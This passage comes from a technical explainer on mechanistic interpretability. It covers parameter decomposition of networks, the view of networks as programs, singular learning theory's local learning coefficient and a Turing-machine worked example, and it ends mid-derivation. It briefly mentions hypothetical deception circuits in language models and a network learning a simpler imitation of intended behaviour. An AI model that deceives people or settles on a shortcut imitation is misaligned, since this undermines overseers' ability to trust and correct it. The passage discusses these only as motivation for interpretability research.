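The normalised cut also depends on how neurons are scaled. If we multiply the weights into h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the normalised cut for the four connections above rises from 0.33 to 0.62, although the function stays the same. Researchers therefore need a rule for setting each neuron's scale before they can compare networks.

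A more serious difficulty is that modules may overlap. The toy network that holds three features in a plane has only two hidden neurons. Every grouping puts each neuron in only one group, so no grouping can give each of the three features its own hidden neuron.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition allows parts to overlap by splitting up each weight. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It treats all the weights as one long list θ and writes that list as a sum of lists of the same length:

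θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C.

A single weight of 5 could then contribute 3 to one part and 2 to another. The parts should be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights; minimal, meaning the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input; and simple, meaning each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

In the toy network with three features, the weights into the hidden layer form a table with one column for each feature:

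| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The natural decomposition gives each column its own part, with zeros elsewhere, and the three parts add up to the whole table.

The original method has to store many copies of the entire network, one for each part. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduces this cost by building the parts from rank-one matrices, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes the result along one direction. For each piece and each input, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

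m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training rewards low importances, but it also requires the network's output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are.

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output would be an easier test, but a false decomposition could pass it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one. It has a separate set of weights for every training example, chosen only to give the right output on that example and labelled important only there. One more part, never labelled important, makes all the parts sum to the network's weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output, although nobody had to look inside the network to build it. It fails when the supposedly unimportant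 parts can be partly present in any combination, because they then disturb the output.

### Results on toy networks

The stochastic method worked well on small networks with a known design. In one network, five features shared two dimensions. The researchers allowed the method 20 pieces, and it used five, one for each feature, while the other 15 stayed negligible. When they added a layer that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged, the method correctly found two more pieces. The original 2025 method failed on this network.

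Those two extra pieces are less definite than the other five. The method identifies the layer they add up to, but other pairs would add up to the same layer, so the split is arbitrary.

Even for a toy network, researchers don't always know in advance what the parts should be. One network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 hidden neurons. The researchers were unsure whether its output weights held 100 mechanisms, one for each function, or a single mechanism that passes everything on. The original method found 100 mechanisms, while the stochastic method found one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* favours the single mechanism because that decomposition reproduces the network more cleanly and the original method depended on a poorly chosen setting. These are good reasons, but the three requirements still leave room for disagreement about what the parts are.

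### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a four-layer transformer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They replaced some of the random shrinking with an adversary, which searches for the combination of unimportant pieces whose shrinking most damages the output. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces available. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each position in a text.

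The number of pieces in use stayed roughly constant as the researchers raised the available number from half the standard amount to four times as much, whereas sparse autoencoders find more features when they are made larger. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, two of them together made the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, so an analysis that took heads as the basic units would have split this mechanism up.

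The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and redirected its output so that the model completed them as surprised faces. The edit worked, though they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition is far from complete. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training computation, so the pieces explain a considerably weaker model. The adversary could also break the decomposition by searching for longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by a standard distance between probability distributions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 40.2 after 320.

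Bushnaq and colleagues point out that requiring perfect resistance to an adversary would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each push an output up or down by 0.01, at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the pieces pushing upwards can shift it by about 5, although none of them matters much in ordinary use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't settle how much resistance is enough, but suggest that it should depend on which changes people want to make.

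A short description can also be unreliable. The model correctly predicted that an angle bracket would close after two letters and a comma. Fourteen pieces were enough to reproduce this prediction when everything else was switched off, but they failed completely against the adversary. For a very similar prediction, the set found by taking the adversary into account had 162 pieces. Even this larger set shows only how strongly the pieces influence one another, which isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

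Parameter decomposition has the same problem as compressibility. It aims for a short description of the computation, but it minimises the number of weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post about the work, doubts that transformers are sparse enough and guesses that the circuits people most need to understand, such as any that drive deception, would be active on many tokens. Results from the small model can't settle this. Its 205 active pieces out of 10,000 look sparse, but they don't explain all of its performance, and a model that small has no elaborate deception to find.

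The developers say in the same post that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. One obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by looking only for the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all part. They tested this on toy networks and small language models, and extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

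### Programs made of small pieces

A program shows how the results of its modules combine, which a list of modules does not. Furman proposes that a network has learned a program if its solution is a composition of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. For example, a logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time.

The limit on each piece's inputs distinguishes a program from a stored table. Suppose the task is to determine whether the number of 1s in a 30-bit string is odd. A single piece that took all 30 bits as input would need a table with 2³⁰ rows, over a billion. A chain of 29 gates, each comparing two bits, needs only 29 tables of four rows, or 116 rows in all.

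Every network is trivially a composition of neurons, even before training, so Furman's claim must be about something that training adds. Similarly, a programmable chip is a generic grid until an engineer configures it as a particular circuit. Image classifiers provide some evidence for the claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a 2020 study in which Olah and colleagues found that one classifier detected cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

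A program in this sense differs from a short description. A program that searches every possible game of chess fits on a few pages, but no network with a few dozen layers could carry out all its steps. A network could also combine millions of small pieces in a way that nobody could summarise briefly.

### Where one program ends and another begins

The program view faces a difficulty that Furman sets out roughly as follows:

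1. Which program a network runs must depend on its weights and not only on its function, because a stored table and the trigonometric method can give the same answers.
2. Programs are discrete. Replacing an addition with a subtraction gives a different program, and there is nothing halfway between the two.
3. Weights are continuous, and a network's function changes continuously as they change. Gradient descent depends on this.
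4. Suppose, then, that each program has its own region of weight space. Take a path from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B, where A has a subroutine that B lacks. The behaviour changes gradually along the whole path, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

A single neuron is enough for an example. Let

f(x) = x + s · ReLU(x − 1),

and let s fall from 1 to 0. At s = 1 the network adds a correction whenever x is above 1, so f(3) = 5. At s = 0 there is no correction and f(3) = 3. In between, f(3) is 4 at s = 0.5 and 3.002 at s = 0.001. Someone could declare that the correction stops counting below s = 0.1, but 0.05 would be just as reasonable.

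A discrete property can change suddenly while everything continuous changes gradually. For example, the equation x² = c has no real solutions when c is negative, one when c is 0 and two when c is positive, although the curve y = x² − c moves smoothly as c changes. So Furman goes too far in suggesting that a sharp boundary would require a sudden change in behaviour, which continuity seems to forbid. The argument does show that gradual changes in behaviour give no reason to put the boundary in one place rather than another.

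A fuzzy boundary between two programs may do no harm if a network's weights stay away from it, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will. Computer chips have a similar boundary because they run discrete programs on continuous voltages. In one common family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0, an input above 2 volts counts as 1, and anything in between is undefined. This works because engineers chose the thresholds and designed the circuits to push voltages away from the gap.

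Networks do pass through that region. In the network that learned modular addition, the trigonometric method formed before the stored answers disappeared, so for a time the network contained some of each. The question of which program it was running then has no good answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks may rely partly on memorised answers or on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

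A defender of the program view can describe such a network as a mixture and say how strong each component is. Suppose that on new pairs of numbers, leftover stored answers give some wrong answer a score of 3, while the trigonometric method gives the right answer a score of 5t, where t is its strength. If t grows steadily from 0 to 1, the network gets these pairs wrong until t passes 0.6, so accuracy jumps even though the mechanism grows gradually. This would fit what Sheppard and colleagues saw in their network that learned division, where regular patterns appeared well before accuracy on new examples rose. Parameter decomposition can also represent mixtures, because its parts add up and their importance can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But a defender who describes the network this way has to say how much of each program it runs, rather than which one, and the answer depends on having the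 right list of programs to begin with.

Furman looks for a natural boundary in degeneracy, the freedom to change weights without changing the function, which singular learning theory studies. In the example with one neuron, this puts the boundary at s = 0, where the 1 inside ReLU(x − 1) could be any other number and f would stay the same. Changing that number would change f even at s = 0.001. The boundary is inconvenient because every network with a nonzero s would count as having the subroutine, however little it mattered, and ordinary training hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero.

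## The geometry of the loss in singular learning theory

Testing whether a weight can move freely gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a correction of strength 0.001 counted as a full subroutine. Singular learning theory instead measures how much room the weights have to vary as the permitted loss shrinks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it over about two decades as a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Researchers who apply it to neural networks think the amount and shape of this room reflect a network's internal structure.

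### Likelihood and posterior

The theory treats a network as a statistical model, in which each setting w of the weights assigns a probability to every possible output. The likelihood of w is the probability it assigns to all the training examples together. If a language model assigns probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 to the actual next tokens in two examples, the likelihood is 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, here (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. For n examples with loss L_n(w), the likelihood is therefore e to the power −nL_n(w).

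Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w).

If one setting of the weights has an average loss 0.001 lower than another, its likelihood after n examples is higher by a factor of exp(0.001n), which is about 2.7 for 1,000 examples and 22,000 for 10,000. But the probability of a region of weights also depends on how many low-loss settings it contains.

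### Regular and singular models

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow Watanabe in calling a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move slightly in each direction. A model whose predicted mean is w³ meets the first condition but fails the second, because the mean's rate of change, 3w², is zero at w = 0.

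Neural networks are singular, and the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons is enough to make them so. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet calls such general symmetries boring. The theory is interesting because different solutions have different degeneracies.

The two-layer network f(x) = abx, with one weight per layer and no ReLU, shows how this can happen. It computes 6x whenever ab = 6, and these solutions form a smooth curve. It computes 0 whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these solutions form a cross. At the centre of the cross, changing either weight alone leaves the function the same, but changing both at once does not. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the difference in shape comes from what the network has learned.

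### Counting nearly optimal weights

Watanabe measured degeneracy over the whole weight space, and Lau and colleagues adapted the measure to the neighbourhood of one trained network. Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss, which is the average over the training distribution and not over one sample from it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

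V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

Four simple losses show how this works, with every weight restricted to values between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Weights with loss at most ε | Size at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
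|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of area πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | strip of area 4√ε | 0.04 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | cross of area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w⁴, one weight | interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the first case, the disc has radius √ε, so its area is πε. In the second, w₁ must lie within √ε of zero but w₂ can take any value, so the region is a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long. The cross has the same exponent as the strip, but the logarithm makes it larger. The last loss has only one solution, w = 0, but is so flat there that the interval is ten times as long as it would be for w².

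A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. Murfet's example of a degenerate model has ten weights, but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, so λ = 8/2 = 4. In such cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. The w⁴ example shows that a weight can affect the loss and still add less than 1/2 to λ.

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near w*, so rescaling or reordering neurons doesn't affect it. The coefficient still depends on the training distribution, which determines the loss.

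The coefficient also helps with the problem that description length depends on precision. Specifying weights to within a loss of ε takes roughly λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so with λ = 4, lowering the permitted loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires about 27 more bits. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theorem about sending data as a message. Their code first describes a model and then uses it to encode the data. The resulting message is longer than one from a code based on the true distribution, and the extra length grows as λ log n, where n is the number of data points.

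### Trading accuracy for simplicity

The free energy of a region U of weight space is

F_n(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The lower it is, the more posterior probability the region has. A rough argument gives its size. After n examples, a setting whose loss is 1/n above the minimum is still about a third as probable as the best one, because exp(−n · 1/n) = 1/e. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of such settings, which shrinks like n^(−λ) apart from logarithms. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

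F_n(U) = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the λ log n term as a penalty for complexity. In a regular model, each weight adds half of log n to the penalty. In a singular model, the coefficient λ sets the penalty, and it can differ between two solutions within the same network. Which solution the posterior favors depends on the tradeoff between loss and degeneracy. Watanabe calls this internal model selection.

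Suppose that solution B has an average loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a coefficient 10 higher. The difference in loss favours B by 0.001n, and the difference in complexity favours A by 10 log n. These are equal at about 117,000 samples. With fewer samples, the posterior puts more weight on A, the simpler but less accurate solution. The odds shift quickly around that point, from about 440 to 1 for A at 110,000 samples to about 2,000 to 1 for B at 125,000. These figures leave out the bounded terms. If those terms favoured A by 50, the switch would come at about 170,000 samples.

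This could cause problems even when the training data are right. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine that B is the behaviour people want and A is a simpler imitation of it. Learning could then settle on A for a long time, even though every example supports B.

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the lower coefficient λ. Watanabe also proved that the average error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n, so in this setting simpler solutions generalise better. But the theorem covers only new data from the training distribution. As Levine points out, nothing in the theory guarantees that the selected solution implements the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that fails on other data.

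### Why degeneracy might carry structure

Moving the weights along a flat direction doesn't change the loss. Suppose two hidden neurons always have the same activation h, and the next layer adds them with weights 3 and 2. The sum is 3h + 2h = 5h, and any other pair of weights that adds up to 5 gives the same result. The loss is flat along that line because the neurons duplicate each other. In f(x) = abx, by contrast, doubling a and halving b cancel out because one weight multiplies the result of the other. The pattern of flat directions therefore contains some information about how the parts of the network combine.

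*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes degeneracies as trade-offs among the parts of an algorithm. It builds on structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that the posterior near a trained network encodes the network's internal structure.

Moving along a flat direction can also change the function a network computes. If the network makes mistakes, a change to its weights could improve its outputs on some examples and worsen them on others, leaving the average loss the same. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. It is zero only if the two networks agree on every training input. It also has a minimum at the original network's weights, even if training stopped before reaching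 a minimum of the ordinary loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measure the coefficient at a chosen loss scale, instead of letting ε go to zero. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, both terms equal 0.0001 when w = 0.1. At loss scales far above that, the fourth power dominates and the coefficient is about 1/4. Far below it, the square dominates and the coefficient is 1/2. A researcher who picks a noise level can then ignore any subroutine with a smaller effect, which makes it easier to decide where one program ends and another begins. They do not specify a level, but suggest that it should depend on the research question.

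More broadly, they proposed removing degeneracy before reverse engineering a network, since weights that do nothing can hide the ones that matter. They identified three sources: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that fire on the same inputs. They designed a new set of coordinates, the Interaction Basis, to remove the first two. Bushnaq's group tested a version of these coordinates in a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. Features interacted more sparsely in small networks, but the group saw no substantial improvement in language models. Bushnaq and Braun then turned to parameter decomposition, which looks for a network's parts directly in its weights.

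### The coefficient of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrow what the coefficient measures by letting only one attention head's weights vary and holding the rest of the network fixed. They can also measure the loss on a different kind of text from the training data.

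They tried this on a two-layer, attention-only language model. They first classified the heads by behaviour, then plotted each head's coefficient over training and clustered the curves. The clusters matched the types. Heads that memorise common sequences of tokens had higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as matching brackets. Induction heads also follow a simple rule: they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it.

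Two induction heads ended training with nearly equal coefficients. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the coefficients using the loss on computer code, one head's was clearly higher, which suggested that it had specialised in code. Removing each head in turn supported this. Without the apparent code head, the model's worst losses tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for ordinary text.

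This success came from comparing several coefficients. Later work has extended that approach, mainly by using the susceptibility, which measures how the network responds to small changes in the data. Researchers have since used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights, according to Levine, though most have yet to be confirmed.

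### What one number leaves out

Losses with different shapes can have the same coefficient. In the plane, w₁² is minimised along a line and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ only at a point, but both have λ = 1/2 and m = 1. In a larger network, λ = 50 could mean 100 weights that each contribute a squared term to the loss, or 200 that each contribute a fourth-power term. Two networks with equal coefficients may therefore use different mechanisms, just as the two induction heads specialised in different text.

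The coefficient also doesn't always distinguish special points from ordinary ones. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies networks whose neurons compute polynomials. At certain points, the set of functions that such a network can compute is itself singular. The coefficient there is half the number of weights that remain after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, the same as at an ordinary point, although one might expect the singularity to lower it.

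A low coefficient also may not make a mechanism easy to understand. Some small networks can solve modular addition exactly with neurons that each use one trigonometric frequency. Levine poses the open problem of whether every exact solution with the smallest coefficient near such a network has that form. The first nontrivial case, addition modulo 5 with nine hidden neurons, was still open in September 2026. A counterexample would show that a solution can be geometrically simple without being easy for people to read.

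### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Watanabe's theorems concern a posterior distribution, but researchers train networks by gradient descent, which produces a single setting of the weights. In the 2024 interview, Murfet said that the step from the posterior to gradient descent was not theoretically justified, and that it was unclear whether the theory's sudden transitions matter in very large models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in ordinary training as still conjectural. Levine calls this link "a central open question".

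The early evidence was correlational. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimated coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero. Ordinary training can therefore favour more degenerate solutions, but these correlations don't show that it does so for the reason the theory gives.

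*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a possible mechanism. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. When it starts at zero loss with a very small learning rate, the noise moves the weights along the set of zero-loss solutions. For the loss x₁⁴x₂², this set is a cross. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the arm where x₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the arm where x₁ = 0. Weights that start on the first arm drift to the centre, cross to the second arm and stay there. In general, the pull towards more degenerate solutions grows without limit as the weights approach them.

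The noise in ordinary gradient descent depends on the training examples and varies with direction. Larsson's theorem also requires a loss that is smooth in a strict sense, which excludes ReLU networks. Larsson describes the limiting motion on each part of the solution set but doesn't prove that the full process converges to it.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the degeneracy of the loss affects how easily the weights can move. Under their assumptions, which include large batches, the weights settle into a modified version of the posterior that gives more probability to regions that training can reach. This brings gradient descent closer to Bayesian inference, but it means the posterior alone can't predict where training will end.

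Wang and Murfet tested the connection by intervening. Their networks classified strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data: checking that the brackets nest properly, and checking only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They adjusted how much each training example counted so as to raise the coefficient of the rule they didn't want. More of the retrained networks then learned the other rule. This is better evidence than a correlation, but changing the data could also have favoured one rule more directly, and Wang and Murfet still call the link between training and the posterior a hypothesis.

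### When a singularity is only approximate

In the forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture for the sake of argument but objects to the use of exact singularities. Singularities are fragile, because almost any small error in an idealised model of the loss destroys them. For example, adding c²w² to w⁴ changes the coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2 for any nonzero c, however small. In Watanabe's limit of unlimited data, only the exact loss matters, so the coefficient of the idealised model may be wrong.

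The obvious reply is to measure at a finite scale, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. With c = 0.01, the squared term starts to matter only when the loss falls to about 10⁻⁸, which takes about 100 million samples. With less data, 1/4 is the more useful number.

This works when there is a clear gap between large effects and small ones, and Vaintrob argues that real networks often lack one. The main example is writing a matrix as a product of two others. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along different directions, and the theory predicts extra degeneracy only if some of them are exactly zero. In trained networks, most of them instead fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the 100th value is 0.1 and the 400th is 0.05, so there is no natural cutoff for treating them as zero. Vaintrob says that treating the small values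 as zero gives a free energy that grows at the wrong rate, but the post leaves out most of the calculation.

Vaintrob's other example is modular addition in networks with many neurons. Another theory accurately predicts the free energy of these networks by treating each neuron's weights as random draws from a fixed distribution. The leading term is then an integral over that distribution, and no single singular point determines it.

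Vaintrob doesn't reject the experiments. Working on modular addition, Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that the estimated coefficient tracks the complexity of what a network has learned, and that it differs between networks that memorise and networks that generalise. In the post, Vaintrob objects to treating such results as confirmation of the theory of singularities, because they show only that measuring how the loss responds to noise is useful.

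The strongest evidence for the coefficient fits this interpretation. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and measured how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), though the fit left out some checkpoints. The estimates therefore reflect how much precision the weights need. But a rise of 0.5 in the loss is far from the limit in which λ is defined, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are exponents of exact singularities.

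### Solutions that training cannot reach

Another forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, signed "KH", argues that the path to a solution is what matters. Gradient descent doesn't find the best weights a network could have. KH cites studies in which researchers delete most of a trained network's connections and retrain what remains. The smaller network often does well from its original starting weights but much worse from new random ones. Good weights for it exist, but training from a typical start doesn't find them.

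KH then describes a landscape with two craters that are identical near their lowest points. One is isolated, and a long valley leads into the other. Far more starting points lead to the second, so training will usually end there. A measure of the ground near the bottom, such as the local learning coefficient, has the same value for both craters. KH suggests that most structures found in practice are ones that training can build in small steps, each useful by itself.

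Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on the theory, replies in the same post that nobody has claimed, at least not for a long time, that gradient descent on realistic networks simply carries out Watanabe's global process. The local theory applies even if training doesn't find the best solution overall. According to this theory, the geometry of the loss controls which structures develop, and the local learning coefficient is probably the most important measure of that geometry, but not the only one.

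If the other measures have to describe valleys far from the final weights, as this reply suggests, the geometry near a trained network may explain what it has learned but not why it learned that instead of something else. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's correction for reachable regions also suggests this. Levine describes a test case, a network of several layers without ReLU that learns in stages and pauses near a series of saddle points, which are level but have directions that lead downhill. The usual coefficient isn't defined at these saddle points, because the volume of nearby weights that do at least as well doesn't shrink to zero. Levine's open problem is to find a replacement and show whether it rises from stage to stage.

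KH also asserts that nothing interesting happens while the weights wander at random along a surface of minimum loss. Larsson's result counts against this claim, because in Larsson's setting the wandering has a direction.

### Estimates and their settings

Nobody can calculate the volume V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient by shaking the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

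λ̂ = nβ (average L_n over sampled weights − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The samples come from the distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

in which the second term pulls them towards w*. For the losses w² and w⁴, without the pull, the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4 exactly, as it should. With n = 100,000, the factor nβ is about 8,700, so an average rise of 0.005 in the loss would give an estimate of about 43. The usual sampler takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step.

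The researcher has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the strength γ of the pull. Urdshals and Urdshals set γ so that the samples cover the whole minimum but don't stray into neighbouring ones. If the pull is too strong, the samples stay too close to w* and the estimate comes out too low. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) reports step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 between experiments, because each experiment needed separate tuning to stay numerically stable.

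*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how estimates of the learning coefficient can go wrong. On a small network, carefully calibrated settings gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings fixed in advance did not transfer and gave 157 ± 57. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

The sampler has no general guarantee of working. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the standard proofs rest on assumptions that fail for degenerate losses. They therefore tested five samplers on networks that compute only linear functions, with up to about 100 million weights, because mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficients. A sampler that adapts its step size to each weight did best, and Urdshals and colleagues used one of this type on the Pythia models. These tests show that sampling can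 work at large scale, but linear networks may be easier to sample than transformers.

For transformers, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the values probably put attention heads in the right order, not that they are accurate. The right order is enough for many of the comparisons above. The close match with rounding supports the estimates, since rounding the weights needs no sampler. Another check would be to use a different estimator. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume around a network by how much its outputs change, without the pull towards w* or long runs of sampling.

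Learning coefficients can be calculated exactly only for simple models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method for doing so that always finishes when the loss is a polynomial in two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound on the local learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as tanh.

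## A worked case: the structure of a small Turing machine

Researchers have no independent record of a trained network's structure to compare with the geometry of its loss. A Turing machine comes with its complete program, so they can work out the geometry around it and check whether that geometry matches the program's structure. Murfet and Troiani do this in *Programs as Singularities*, using a construction from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021).

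### A machine that looks for an A

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table. For each combination of a symbol and a state, a row of the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. Murfet and Troiani's main example decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A:

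| Row (symbol, state) | Next state | Symbol to write | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank, reject) | reject | blank | stay |
| (blank, accept) | accept | blank | stay |
| (A, reject) | accept | A | stay |
| (A, accept) | accept | A | stay |
| (B, reject) | reject | B | right |
| (B, accept) | accept | B | stay |

The machine starts in the reject state with its head on the first symbol. Given BA, it reads the B, stays in reject and moves right. It then reads the A and switches to accept, which it never leaves. Murfet and Troiani run it for exactly two steps on six equally likely inputs: A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. It ends in the correct state on all six.

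### Errors in reading the code

A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a written copy of its table. Murfet and Troiani use a simplified version, which handles only machines with a fixed set of symbols and states. It keeps the table on one tape, the simulated machine's tape on a second and the simulated state on a third. For each simulated step, it compares each row of the table, from top to bottom, with the current symbol and state. When a row matches, it copies that row's instructions to a fourth tape, replacing anything already there. It carries out the instructions on the fourth tape after checking the last row. With a six-row table, one simulated step takes 65 steps of the universal machine.

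To place these discrete tables in a continuous space, Murfet and Troiani suppose that the universal machine sometimes misreads an entry. For example, it might read "accept" as "reject" with probability w and correctly with probability 1 − w. The machine samples independently each time it uses the entry.

In each row of the table, the universal machine can misread the symbol to write in two ways, the next state in one way and the move in two ways. Each row therefore has five error probabilities, and the thirty probabilities for the whole table are the coordinates of the space. The original machine is the point where all thirty are zero. Other machines with the same symbols and states are at corners where some of the probabilities are 1, and the points in between are noisy codes.

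The loss H(w) of a noisy code w is the average, over the six inputs, of the squared probability of a wrong final state. Murfet and Troiani prove that near the original machine, H has the same learning coefficient as the usual statistical loss, and the same flat directions to second order.

### Counting the errors that matter

An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, is a record of which readings went wrong during a run, and how. For each coordinate i and input x, the influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of syndromes with a single error, of type i, that make the final state wrong. This number can be more than 1 because the universal machine may use the same entry several times in a run, and each use can go wrong separately.

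When all the error probabilities are small, two errors in one run are rare. The probability of a wrong answer on x is then roughly

w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + w₃₀g₃₀(x).

Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives H to second order. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of H, which describes how steeply H curves in each direction. Its entries are therefore

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)],

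where E is the average over inputs and the derivatives are taken at the original machine.

If two types of error never affect the same input, the product gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is always zero, and so is the corresponding entry of the Hessian. H curves in every direction only if no type of error has an influence function that is a combination of the others. Otherwise, the effects cancel in some direction, and H is flat to second order in that direction.

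### Four curved directions out of thirty

For 24 of the thirty coordinates, no single error changes any of the six answers. The machine never reaches a blank in the accept state, for example, so nothing in that row matters. Writing the wrong symbol over a B in the reject state is harmless too, because the head then moves away. The other six coordinates do matter:

| Error probability | Row | Misreading | Syndromes that give a wrong answer |
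|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank, reject | accept instead of reject | B: 1 |
| b | A, reject | reject instead of accept | BA: 1 |
| c | A, accept | reject instead of accept | A: 1, AB: 1, AA: 1 |
| d | B, reject | accept instead of reject | B: 1, BA: 1, BB: 2 |
| e | B, reject | stay instead of right | BA: 2 |
| f | B, reject | left instead of right | BA: 1 |

Putting these counts into the formula gives, to second order,

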